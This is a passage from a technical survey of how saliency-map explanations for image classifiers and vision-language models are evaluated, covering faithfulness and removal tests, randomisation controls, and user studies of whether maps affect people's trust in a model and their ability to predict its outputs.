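| Curved path from a generator (PixelDiT) | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| Expected Gaussian IG | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

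Guided Grad-CAM had the highest pointing-game score of all 15 methods but a faithfulness correlation of about zero, making it the benchmark's clearest case of a map that finds the object without showing what affects the prediction. Its maps also changed little between classes. This need not contradict the original class study, which used photographs with two kinds of object. Most pictures in the benchmark contain only one, so a map for an absent class can easily highlight the object that is present. Guided Backpropagation beat the gradient on deletion but did much worse on insertion, so either method could look better if only one score were reported.

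The benchmark's ranking has two limitations. Kavak and Wachinger could run the two guided methods on only one of the classifiers, so those methods' scores average over fewer settings. They also used a single fill, the average colour of the training images, for every removal measure. Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings change with the fill, so a different fill might change the order of the methods. The finding about generators is better supported, because it rests on direct comparisons between versions of one method, and those agree across several kinds of measure.

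### Removal tests on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and writes a response, so there is no class score to track. Researchers track the likelihood of the response instead. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, let the model write its response once, keep those words fixed, and recompute their probability as they remove parts of the input. The pieces removed are tokens, meaning patches of the picture and short pieces of the prompt. Their score for a response of $n$ tokens is the geometric mean of the probabilities:

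$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t)\right)$$

where $p(y_t)$ is the probability of token $t$ given the damaged input and the earlier words of the response.

Tests on Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, showed that existing attribution methods ranked the picture too low when they ranked picture and text together. Tests on classifiers could not have shown this fault. In one example the model correctly counted two dogs, but two of the methods had no part of the picture among their ten highest-ranked tokens, which included answer letters and punctuation. Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, put seven patches of the picture in the top ten. Over six sets of visual reasoning questions, it raised the insertion score for picture and text together by 7.1% and lowered the deletion score by 18.0%. VTRACE sets the balance between picture and text by masking each of them entirely and measuring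 the drop in the response's likelihood. The test measures something close to this, so some of VTRACE's advantage in the joint ranking comes from that similarity. VTRACE also led on MMStar, one of the six sets, when the test removed only parts of the picture and the balance therefore had no effect.

The length of a response also affects the score. Suppose the probability of the word "two" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the dogs disappear, and every other word stays at 0.9. The score falls from 0.9 to 0.43 in a three-word response, but only to 0.88 in a hundred-word response. A map can therefore do well by highlighting the evidence for most of the words, even if it misses the evidence for the answer.

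A related difficulty is that a language model can guess much of a sentence without seeing the image. To address this, *Saliency-R1* (2026) rescales the likelihood of the response, using a blank image and the original as reference points. It reports the result after removing or restoring 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, and avoids the most heavily damaged images.

### What a good or bad score justifies saying

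| Test | What a good score supports | What a bad score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled weights | The map depends on the weights somehow, as a map of pure noise may also seem to | On these images, the map cannot distinguish this trained network from a scrambled one |
| Shuffled labels | The map depends on what the network learned from the labels | The map does not show what connects these images to their labels |
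| Deletion | Replacing the highlighted pixels with this fill lowers the output quickly | The map missed important pixels, or the fill did not remove what they contained |
| Insertion | The highlighted pixels restore the output quickly from this starting image | The highlighted pixels are not enough on their own, from this starting image |
| ROAR | The removed areas held information about the label that a new network could not find elsewhere | A new network can manage without them, whatever the original network used |

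*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, and even "necessary" must be qualified by the images and models tested. Failing the tests is a good reason not to use a method to debug a similar model on similar pictures, but a weaker reason to discard it everywhere. Adebayo and colleagues hoped that their tests would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

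Removal scores are more meaningful when compared with controls that don't depend on the model, such as random blocks and an edge detector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter control, a statistical test based on randomisation. A researcher chooses a measure of how good an explanation is, such as the correlation between a map's scores and the actual effects of changing the image, and computes it for the trained network and for a number of random networks, each with its own map. If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, the probability of a result that good by chance is at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. With 100 random networks, it is about 1%. A map of fresh random noise would no longer pass, because it correlates no better with the effects in a trained network than in a random one.

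## Experiments on whether maps make people trust a model

To learn how a saliency map affects people's trust, researchers have to ask people or watch what they do, because tests on models alone can't measure it. The quickest way is to have people vote between two maps.

### Votes between two maps

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced a variant of Grad-CAM that highlights more of each object. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over a whole feature map, so a pattern that covers only a few cells gets a small weight. Their illustration has three feature maps of 80 cells, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells. The gradient is 1 at each active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the two smaller patterns nearly vanish. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead:

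$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

In the illustration, $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the number of active cells in the feature map, so all three weights are 1 and the three patterns are equally bright. (In a real network, the method computes $\alpha$ from higher derivatives of the score.)

For the vote, 13 people with no knowledge of the field saw 250 ImageNet photographs, each with its class name and both methods' maps. They chose the map that best described the object, or answered "same". Each photograph was worth one point, divided in proportion to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points and Grad-CAM 56.08, with 84.23 for "same". Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM++ inspires greater trust in the model.

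The vote measured plausibility, because a person who knows that a photograph shows a snake can see which highlight covers the snake better without thinking about the model. Both maps explained the same predictions by the same network, VGG-16. Extra trust would have been warranted only if the Grad-CAM++ maps gave people better information about the network, which the vote did not test. The original Grad-CAM trust study at least compared two networks of different quality. The photographs in the vote came from the five classes that VGG-16 recognised best, so there was little chance of seeing whether a good-looking map makes people trust a wrong label.

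Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They multiplied each photograph by its map, which darkens everything outside the highlight, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On ImageNet the average drop was 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. But a uniformly bright map would leave the photograph unchanged and score a perfect 0%. Larger highlights may do better on both the vote and the faithfulness score, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that people prefer faithful maps.

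### Belief in right and wrong predictions

A better experiment includes wrong predictions and checks whether people believe them less. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of this kind on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 950 people, 50 in each study. They compared Grad-CAM with three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet scores small patches of the image and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the actual calculation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training photographs. The studies used photographs from ImageNet and from CUB, a collection covering 200 bird species. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they knew about birds.

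In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were in it.

| Method | Photographs | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
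| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. For Grad-CAM on birds, they believed right predictions 5 points more often than wrong ones, but each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could be chance. Even if it is real, it is of little practical use, because with a classifier that is right 80% of the time, about 81% of the predictions that participants believed would be right.

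Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. There is good evidence that participants trusted wrong predictions, but the studies had no condition without explanations. Kim and colleagues left it out because the class names were hidden, so participants would have had no basis for judging the predictions. People may therefore believe about two thirds of a model's predictions even without the maps.

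*CX-ToM* (2021) describes an experiment with 120 people from a university's psychology subject pool. One group saw only the model's answers, and another also saw saliency maps. The maps did not improve justified positive or negative trust, which roughly mean trusting a model where it succeeds and distrusting it where it fails.

In HIVE's main task, the distinction task, participants saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, participants chose the correct class 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

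Participants could have reached the 71.2% without being able to detect the model's errors. If the map for the model's predicted class usually looks the most convincing of the four, someone who always picks the most convincing map will usually be right when the model is right and wrong when it is wrong. Answers to another question fit this explanation. When Kim and colleagues asked which class the model had predicted, participants identified it in 69.2% of cases when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. For wrong predictions, they were about twice as good at identifying the model's choice as at identifying the correct class. The Grad-CAM maps gave participants some information about which class the model preferred, but that doesn't help them decide whether to believe the prediction.

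BagNet's maps are faithful by construction, because it predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total. In the agreement task, people told its right predictions from its wrong ones better than they did with Grad-CAM on birds, but worse on ImageNet. To find BagNet's prediction among four heatmaps, they only had to pick the one with the most red and least blue. They did so in 50.4% of cases when BagNet had classified the bird correctly and 30.0% when it had not. Kim and colleagues think the heatmaps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart. The comparison with Grad-CAM is imperfect because the two methods explained different networks, but the results show that people can miss the information in a faithful map.

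Kim and colleagues also scored the Grad-CAM maps with three measures of overlap with the object, including the pointing game, and found almost no correlation with participants' confidence. People in the Grad-CAM++ vote did prefer maps that covered the object better, but they were comparing two maps of an object they could name, whereas participants in the agreement task judged a single map for a class they could not name. In the distinction task on ImageNet, people did slightly worse when they were shown the name of the true class. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name may have led them to favour maps that located the object well, which is a poor guide to whether a prediction is right.

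At the end of each study, participants stated how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead of the one with explanations. On average they required 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for a grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for autonomous driving. They would therefore choose a driving system with explanations that is right 80% of the time over one without them that is right 90% of the time. They answered after seeing their task results, which had slightly lowered their ratings of how well they understood the method. The question was hypothetical, so a high answer had no consequences for them. Still, people apparently value an explanation even after it has helped them little, and a developer who relied on these answers could deploy a worse model.

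Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for its small scale and for using fine-grained ratings, which people may interpret differently. Their other objections mostly concern how the studies presented the two prototype models. For Grad-CAM, the choice of participants matters more. Hiding the class names isolated the effect of the maps, but it also removed the task knowledge people need to use a faithful map. For example, a birdwatcher who is told the species can check whether highlighted wing bars are characteristic of it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal study would involve domain experts or a system's real users.

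Studies of medical staff have had mixed results. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted about half of the false AI diagnoses they saw, and heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other kind of explanation. But each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per method, so the ranking of methods is uncertain. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays and found that written explanations caused over-reliance, but adding saliency maps reduced it.

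### Does trust follow faithfulness?

To answer this, an experiment has to change how faithful the maps are and leave the predictions alone. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, did this in a randomised trial with 1,058 people, who guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Apart from a control group, the main groups saw a model's estimate before guessing, and three of them also saw a map. The estimates always came from the same model, but the maps had different origins:

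- The first group saw Integrated Gradients maps of that model, which focused on details of the face such as the area around the eyes.
- The second group saw maps of another model, trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background varied with age. These often marked the background as well as the face.
- The third group saw random blobs near the edge of the photograph.

Chu and colleagues measured trust as the difference in years between a participant's guess and the model's estimate. None of the maps changed this difference significantly compared with showing the estimate alone, and the three groups did not differ significantly from each other. This was also true when the model's estimate was poor. Participants later rated how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations seemed, giving the real maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random blobs 4.71. Some noticed that the blobs were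 in the wrong place. One wrote that the model did a poor job of recognising faces, "but the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

That comment suggests why the maps mattered so little. People can estimate an age for themselves, so they can check the model's answer. A ranger with pictures too dim to tell wolves from huskies can't do this and might pay more attention to the map. The trial also does not rule out a moderate effect. Within its confidence intervals, the real maps could have brought guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the model's estimate, and the random ones could have moved them up to 1.48 years further away, changes of 30% to 40%. Chu and colleagues also drew the real maps from absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues had found that Integrated Gradients maps in this form hardly change when the weights are scrambled, so the real maps may not have been very faithful.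 The random blobs are a stronger test because they had no connection with any model.

Researchers have found clearer effects outside computer vision. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), where people judged whether texts were deceptive, highlighting random words increased trust in the model's labels, though less than a genuine heatmap did. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), only unfaithful explanations reduced trust in a text classifier with medium accuracy, but both faithful and unfaithful ones reduced trust in a classifier with high accuracy. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), misleading explanations led domain experts to trust a model that they found untrustworthy when they saw how it really worked. Their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. People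 can therefore respond sensibly to an explanation and still be misled, because they have no way of knowing that it is false.

Blurred photographs provide another way of changing the maps. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, found that blurring can shift Grad-CAM's highlight from a fish to the man holding it, even if the network still answers "fish". They trained a new network on blurred photographs with two main aims, to predict the right label and to produce the map that an ordinary network gives for the sharp photograph. In its simplest form, the quantity that training minimises is

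$$L = L_y(y, \hat{y}) + \omega_M L_M(\tilde{M}, \hat{M})$$

where $L_y$ measures errors in the label, $L_M$ is the squared difference between the sharp photograph's map $\tilde{M}$ and the new network's map $\hat{M}$, and $\omega_M$ sets how much the map counts.

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim call a map faithful if it correlates with the map for the sharp photograph, which is not the usual meaning of the term. They accept that the ordinary network's shifted maps "truly reflect the model reasoning", but object that these maps conflict with what users expect. Their experiments with people therefore mostly measure the effect of plausibility.

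In the first experiment, 32 people saw three maps side by side for each photograph and rated how well each one represented the label. On blurred photographs, the map taken from the sharp version got the highest average rating, 7.83 out of 10, even though it described how a network responded to a different picture. The new network's maps averaged between 6.00 and 7.21, depending on the blur, and the ordinary network's averaged between 3.05 and 4.98.

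The second experiment, with 155 people, also measured usefulness. Participants saw a photograph with a label and one map, and rated how likely each of ten labels was. Under weak blur, they chose the wrong label 18.2% of the time with the ordinary network's maps and 9.5% of the time with the new network's. They also rated the new maps as more helpful, at 1.56 against 0.15 on a scale from −3 to 3. Under strong blur, they again rated the new maps as more helpful, at 0.60 against −0.49, even though the new maps did not improve their answers.

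The new network was also more accurate on blurred photographs, so in this case the more convincing maps came from the better model, but the method doesn't guarantee that. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim warn that someone could use the same kind of training to make an unfair model produce fair-looking explanations.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also changed the network and kept the attribution method the same. They produced plain gradient maps for three versions of a network. The first had ordinary training, and the second had adversarial training, in which each training image is altered slightly to cause as much error as possible. The network learns to ignore such alterations, and its gradient maps become less speckled. The third combined adversarial training with a step that blurs the feature maps inside the network.

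The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. They saw maps for small pictures of clothing (FMNIST) and of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10). For each map, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." The table shows their answers alongside measurements of the networks. The faithfulness score, ROAD, is higher when removing the highlighted pixels does more damage.

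| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness, clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy on normal images, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on normal images, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on attacked images, clothing | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
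| Accuracy on attacked images, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

Trust rose by more than a point while the faithfulness scores barely changed. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map tends to improve its ROAD score, so even the small rise in the last column may not be a gain in faithfulness. The students' comments suggest that trust rose because of how the maps looked. They called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and praised the blurred version because it "better matches the object". The study shows that trust can differ greatly without a large difference in faithfulness, but it cannot show that people would ignore such a difference, since faithfulness hardly varied.

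The networks that the students trusted more made about twice as many mistakes on normal images but were far more reliable on images that an attacker had altered. Whether they deserved the extra trust therefore depends on what people trusted them to do. The rating question did not specify either kind of image, and nothing on the screen showed the students how the networks differed. A company that chose its network by these ratings would lose 10 points of accuracy on normal images, perhaps without knowing that it had gained protection against attacks.

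Trust ratings can also differ from what people do. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) found that users reported low trust in a model for chest X-rays but mostly went along with the explanations of its wrong predictions. The evidence for this over-reliance is weak, since it is largely the lack of a statistically significant difference. But if the pattern is real, judging these users by a questionnaire alone would have made them seem too cautious to be misled.

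### Telling people about a model's limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether warning people about a model's weaknesses helps them calibrate their trust in it. The 418 participants, all in the UK and without special expertise, each judged 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Each prediction came with a malignancy score, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the model, and a smoothed Integrated Gradients map with an expert-drawn outline of the lesion. Everyone saw all three, so the experiment did not test what the map contributed.

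The five groups received different introductions to the system. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image can greatly change the prediction and the map. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and the system's accuracy.

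The warning increased trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the predictions averaged about 0.73 in the group that received it and 0.67 in the group without examples. The warned group's trust did not differ significantly from that of the three groups that had seen examples without a warning, so the examples or the longer introduction may explain part of the increase. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference disappeared once Ventura and colleagues controlled for how readily each person trusts AI.

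Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the model's performance, using six benchmarks for performance, such as accuracy on the cases the participant saw. For trust in the predictions, the warned group differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases. The set accounted for an average of 30.6% of the variation in the distance between ratings and performance, while the introductions added only 3.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions in their set were.

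That conclusion does not follow, because most of the benchmarks change from set to set. Suppose the model gets 50% of one set right and 70% of another, and everyone rates their trust at 70% for both. Their ratings are 20 points from the benchmark in the first set and match it in the second, although nobody has noticed the difference in accuracy. The trust ratings themselves are better evidence, and the choice of set explained only 6.4% of their variation.

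Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is not surprising, since participants were not told the true diagnoses and so had no feedback to learn from. The measure also captures only part of calibrated trust, because it compares a person's average rating with the model's average performance. Someone who rated every prediction 70 would count as perfectly calibrated on a set where 70% of the predictions were right, without distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones.

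## Experiments on whether maps help people predict a model

People can trust a model more, or feel that they understand it, without learning anything about it. The students in Bhusal and colleagues' study, for example, gave higher trust ratings to networks with tidier maps. Other researchers have therefore asked people to predict a model's output for a new image, because running the model shows whether the prediction is right.

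### Why the map should disappear before the test

Colin and colleagues define understanding a model's rules as being able to use them to predict its output. For example, a ranger who correctly predicts that a classifier will output "wolf" for a new photograph of a husky in snow has probably worked out what the classifier relies on. A simple linear model counts as interpretable under this definition because a person can predict its output for any input.

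A participant's prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. People can therefore score well using only their own knowledge. If a classifier labels 95% of animal photographs correctly, someone who just names the animal will predict 95% of its outputs. To prevent this in tasks with familiar animals, Colin and colleagues chose photographs that the model labeled correctly only half the time, so someone who just named the animal would score 50%.

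A map shown during the test can also reveal the model's prediction. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, describe a bird detector whose maps highlight the top half of the picture when it detects a bird and the bottom half when it does not. People could soon predict every output from these maps without learning what the detector responds to. The same problem may have occurred to a lesser degree in HIVE, where participants could often find the model's prediction by picking the most convincing of four maps. Colin and colleagues show maps only with the training examples, so that people have to rely on the rules they have learned during the test.

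This makes the test stricter than ordinary use, in which the ranger sees a label and its map together and never has to guess the label. But when deciding whether to use the classifier in a snowier forest, the ranger has no labels or maps from that forest yet, so the decision depends on the kind of knowledge the test measures.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 723 of them passed the screening. Each person did one of three tasks, in three rounds. In each round they studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Six groups studied the five images with maps, each group's from a different attribution method, and a seventh saw no maps. An eighth group saw control maps, which mark what tends to attract people's attention and use no information from the model. If the control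 maps had helped as much as the others, the maps' benefit might have come from extra attention to the images.

The utility score divides the accuracy of people who trained with maps by the accuracy of people who trained without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi_{\text{maps}}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi_{\text{no maps}}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for a new image $x$, and $\psi(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ examples. The overall score combines the ratios from the three rounds, and a score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

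The first task used a network that tells wolves from huskies by the background. The second used a network that distinguishes the leaves of two plant families, which Colin and colleagues chose because a leaf's overall shape does not reveal its family. The third used ResNet-50 with kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confuses. In the table, an asterisk marks scores significantly better than those from training without maps.

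| Maps seen in training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (no information from the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On images of wolves and huskies, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 82.5% of the model's outputs on average, against 61.6% for people who had trained without maps. The Grad-CAM group had already reached 77.6% after the first five examples. This is good evidence that maps can teach people what a model relies on, because people made their predictions without seeing the maps, and knowing the animals gave them no advantage.

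The leaf scores look much lower than the wolf scores partly because each score is divided by the accuracy of people who trained without maps. Those people correctly predicted 75.2% of the leaf outputs, so perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33, compared with 1.62 on wolves. The best methods were closer in the share of errors they removed, with Grad-CAM removing 54% on wolves and SmoothGrad 40% on leaves.

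No method was best on both tasks. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because the networks used features of different sizes. Snow and grass fill large areas, which Grad-CAM and occlusion show as large blobs, while a plain gradient map breaks them into specks. The leaf network seemed to rely on veins and edges, which are too fine for a Grad-CAM cell but which a gradient map can show. A developer who doesn't know whether a model relies on large or small features therefore has reason to look at both kinds of map.

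Colin and colleagues also conclude from the control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The scores of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 support this only weakly, since 1.02 is slightly better than the score with no explanation. The scores do show that maps without information about the model brought no clear benefit on any task.

None of the methods helped people predict the model's answers on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows which part of an image matters to the model, but not what about that part matters. Suppose ResNet-50 tells the two foxes apart by the shape of their ears. The maps would highlight the ears of both, and a person would still not know whether pointed or rounded ears led to the answer "red fox". With snow and grass, the location is enough, because a person can see which of the two is highlighted.

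Colin and colleagues tested this idea by cutting out the regions that each method highlighted and using a neural network to estimate how similar the regions from the two classes would look to a person. Similarity was highest for the foxes, at 0.378 to 0.410 depending on the method, and lowest for the wolves and huskies, at 0.241 to 0.309. They suggest that maps stop helping when similarity exceeds some threshold. Their leaf results contradict a fixed threshold, since Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411 there and still helped significantly. The foxes are also a single pair of classes, chosen because the network confuses them, so the result does not show that maps are useless on ImageNet in general. The basic argument still holds, because highlighting an ear does not describe the ear's shape.

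### Predicting a model's mistakes

The fox task was designed to test whether maps help people understand a model's failures, and earlier experiments had already found that people were bad at predicting those failures. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a version of VGG-16 would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples with the network's output for each. Half of the participants also saw a map beside each example, but nobody saw a map of the test photograph. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer.

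Participants who saw saliency maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's answers, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it amounts to less than one photograph in 14. Across all groups, people correctly predicted the network's answer in 79.4% of the cases where it correctly reported an animal, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the cases where it missed an animal. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

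Maps are of little help when a network misses an animal, because something absent may have caused the error. Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that the maps for such cases usually highlighted very little. The maps also changed what participants paid attention to. When participants with maps were asked what the network responded to, 83.9% of the features they mentioned were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears. The figure was 54.6% for participants without maps, who more often mentioned colour or the background. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may divert people from properties such as lighting and contrast, which affect the output but have no particular location.

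Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used only photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. Their 150 crowd workers saw each photograph with its correct label and chose the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five maps of each photograph, one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from a method that blacks out the less important regions. The maps lowered accuracy from 81% to 73% in a first experiment and from 73% to 63% in a second, which showed the same 200 photographs with and without maps to separate groups of workers.

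The test left little room for maps to help. Shen and Huang drew the four other options at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so people could often find the answer by common sense. If a classifier mistakes a husky for something else and the options are "wolf", "teapot", "violin", "pizza" and "bus", people can pick "wolf" without a map. In the second experiment, workers without maps correctly guessed 84% of the mistakes between similar-looking things, while workers with maps guessed only 66%. The five maps may have distracted people from the obvious choice, in which case the result reflects the crowded screen more than any one method.

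That explanation is less satisfying for mistakes caused by the background, such as the label "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. Maps lowered accuracy on these from 59% to 41%, although they ought to help most with such mistakes. The second experiment included only 18 of these photographs, and Shen and Huang sorted the mistakes by apparent cause without establishing what the classifier had used. They offer several possible reasons for the decline, including that attribution methods may work poorly when the classifier has failed.

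Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* that people predict an AI's mistakes badly because they assume it sees what they see. In the experiment, 631 people predicted which of two labels a version of ResNet-50 had chosen for each of 150 photographs. Without explanations, their predictions were right 85.3% of the time when the network was correct and 32.5% when it was wrong. The more familiar the categories were, the more readily people assumed that the network would get them right.

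Bayesian Teaching chooses explanations by estimating how far each will move a simulated person towards the network's answer. Yang and colleagues used it to select example photographs and to compute saliency maps, which they showed on both the examples and the test photographs. Participants who saw the examples and all the maps predicted 44.0% of the network's mistakes and 78.9% of its correct outputs. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%. Comparisons across all 15 groups linked the maps to better prediction of mistakes, while well-chosen examples mainly helped participants predict correct outputs.

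Yang and colleagues conclude that maps help people see the AI as having views of its own. Their figures also fit a simpler account, that maps made people more doubtful in general. Maps reduced the tendency to expect the correct label by 0.43 when the network was wrong and by 0.56 when it was right, on the logarithmic scale of their statistical model, so participants did not get better at telling the two situations apart. Doubt raised their scores because the network was wrong on 100 of the 150 photographs. If it had been right on three quarters of them, the same response rates would have given 72% correct predictions without explanations and 70% with the full set.

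General doubt can still be useful to someone who trusts a model too much, but maps do not reliably produce it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, describes the opposite bias, in which maps lead people to infer that the AI is correct. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a theory that could account for both effects. It holds that people expect an AI to decide as they would and interpret a map by comparing it with the explanation they would have given. A match suggests to them that the AI agrees, and a mismatch that it does not. The theory's calculations matched what participants predicted in an experiment with image classifiers. If the theory is right, people judge even a faithful map by its plausibility, so when a model misclassifies an image, a plausible map will lead them to expect the correct label.

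Im and colleagues tested people with some experience of machine learning on two tasks that resemble a developer's work. In the first, participants chose which of two detectors of buses and trains would label a photograph correctly. The researchers had made one detector worse by training it on cars, vans and trucks instead. In the second, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a detector's answer. One of the seven groups saw no maps. The others saw maps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an "oracle", either only with the participants' 32 training examples or during the test too. The oracle was an artificial map that followed simple rules and, in the first task, always indicated the better detector.

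No group differed significantly from the group without maps. People choosing between detectors were right 67.8% of the time without maps and 75.6% of the time when they could see the oracle throughout. The study had 42 usable participants, about six in each group, so it could have missed even a fairly large benefit. It is weak evidence that maps don't help, but better evidence that people don't automatically find the answer in a map that contains it.

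The SmoothGrad results may help explain why it matters whether people can see the maps during the test. People who saw these maps only in training chose the better detector in 80.0% of cases, compared with 48.9% for people who also had them during the test. The groups were small, so the gap may be chance, but participants' comments suggest an explanation. Of those who had maps only in training, 38.9% mentioned looking for similar training examples, compared with 5.6% of those who kept their maps. Another 16.7% of those who kept their maps described only how they had read them. Seeing a map during the test can give away the answer, but it may also distract people from what they learned from the examples.

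The oracle results also show a limit of using prediction to test understanding. Among people who saw the oracle, 41.7% mentioned that a detector wrongly responded to cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of people without maps. The oracle group still did not make clearly better choices. Being able to describe the fault might be more useful to a developer than a few extra correct predictions, because the developer would then know which training photographs to check.

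### Trust, ability and metrics in one study

Unlike the experiments above, Kares and colleagues compared people's predictions with their trust in the same maps. They tested Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and also scored the maps with seven metrics. The participants (the paper gives both 166 and 168 as the final sample) were graduates in information and communication technology, and each saw maps from one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they studied three photographs with their maps. They then estimated what percentage of images in the class ResNet-50 labels correctly, and judged which of six more photographs it would get right.

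| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in the estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

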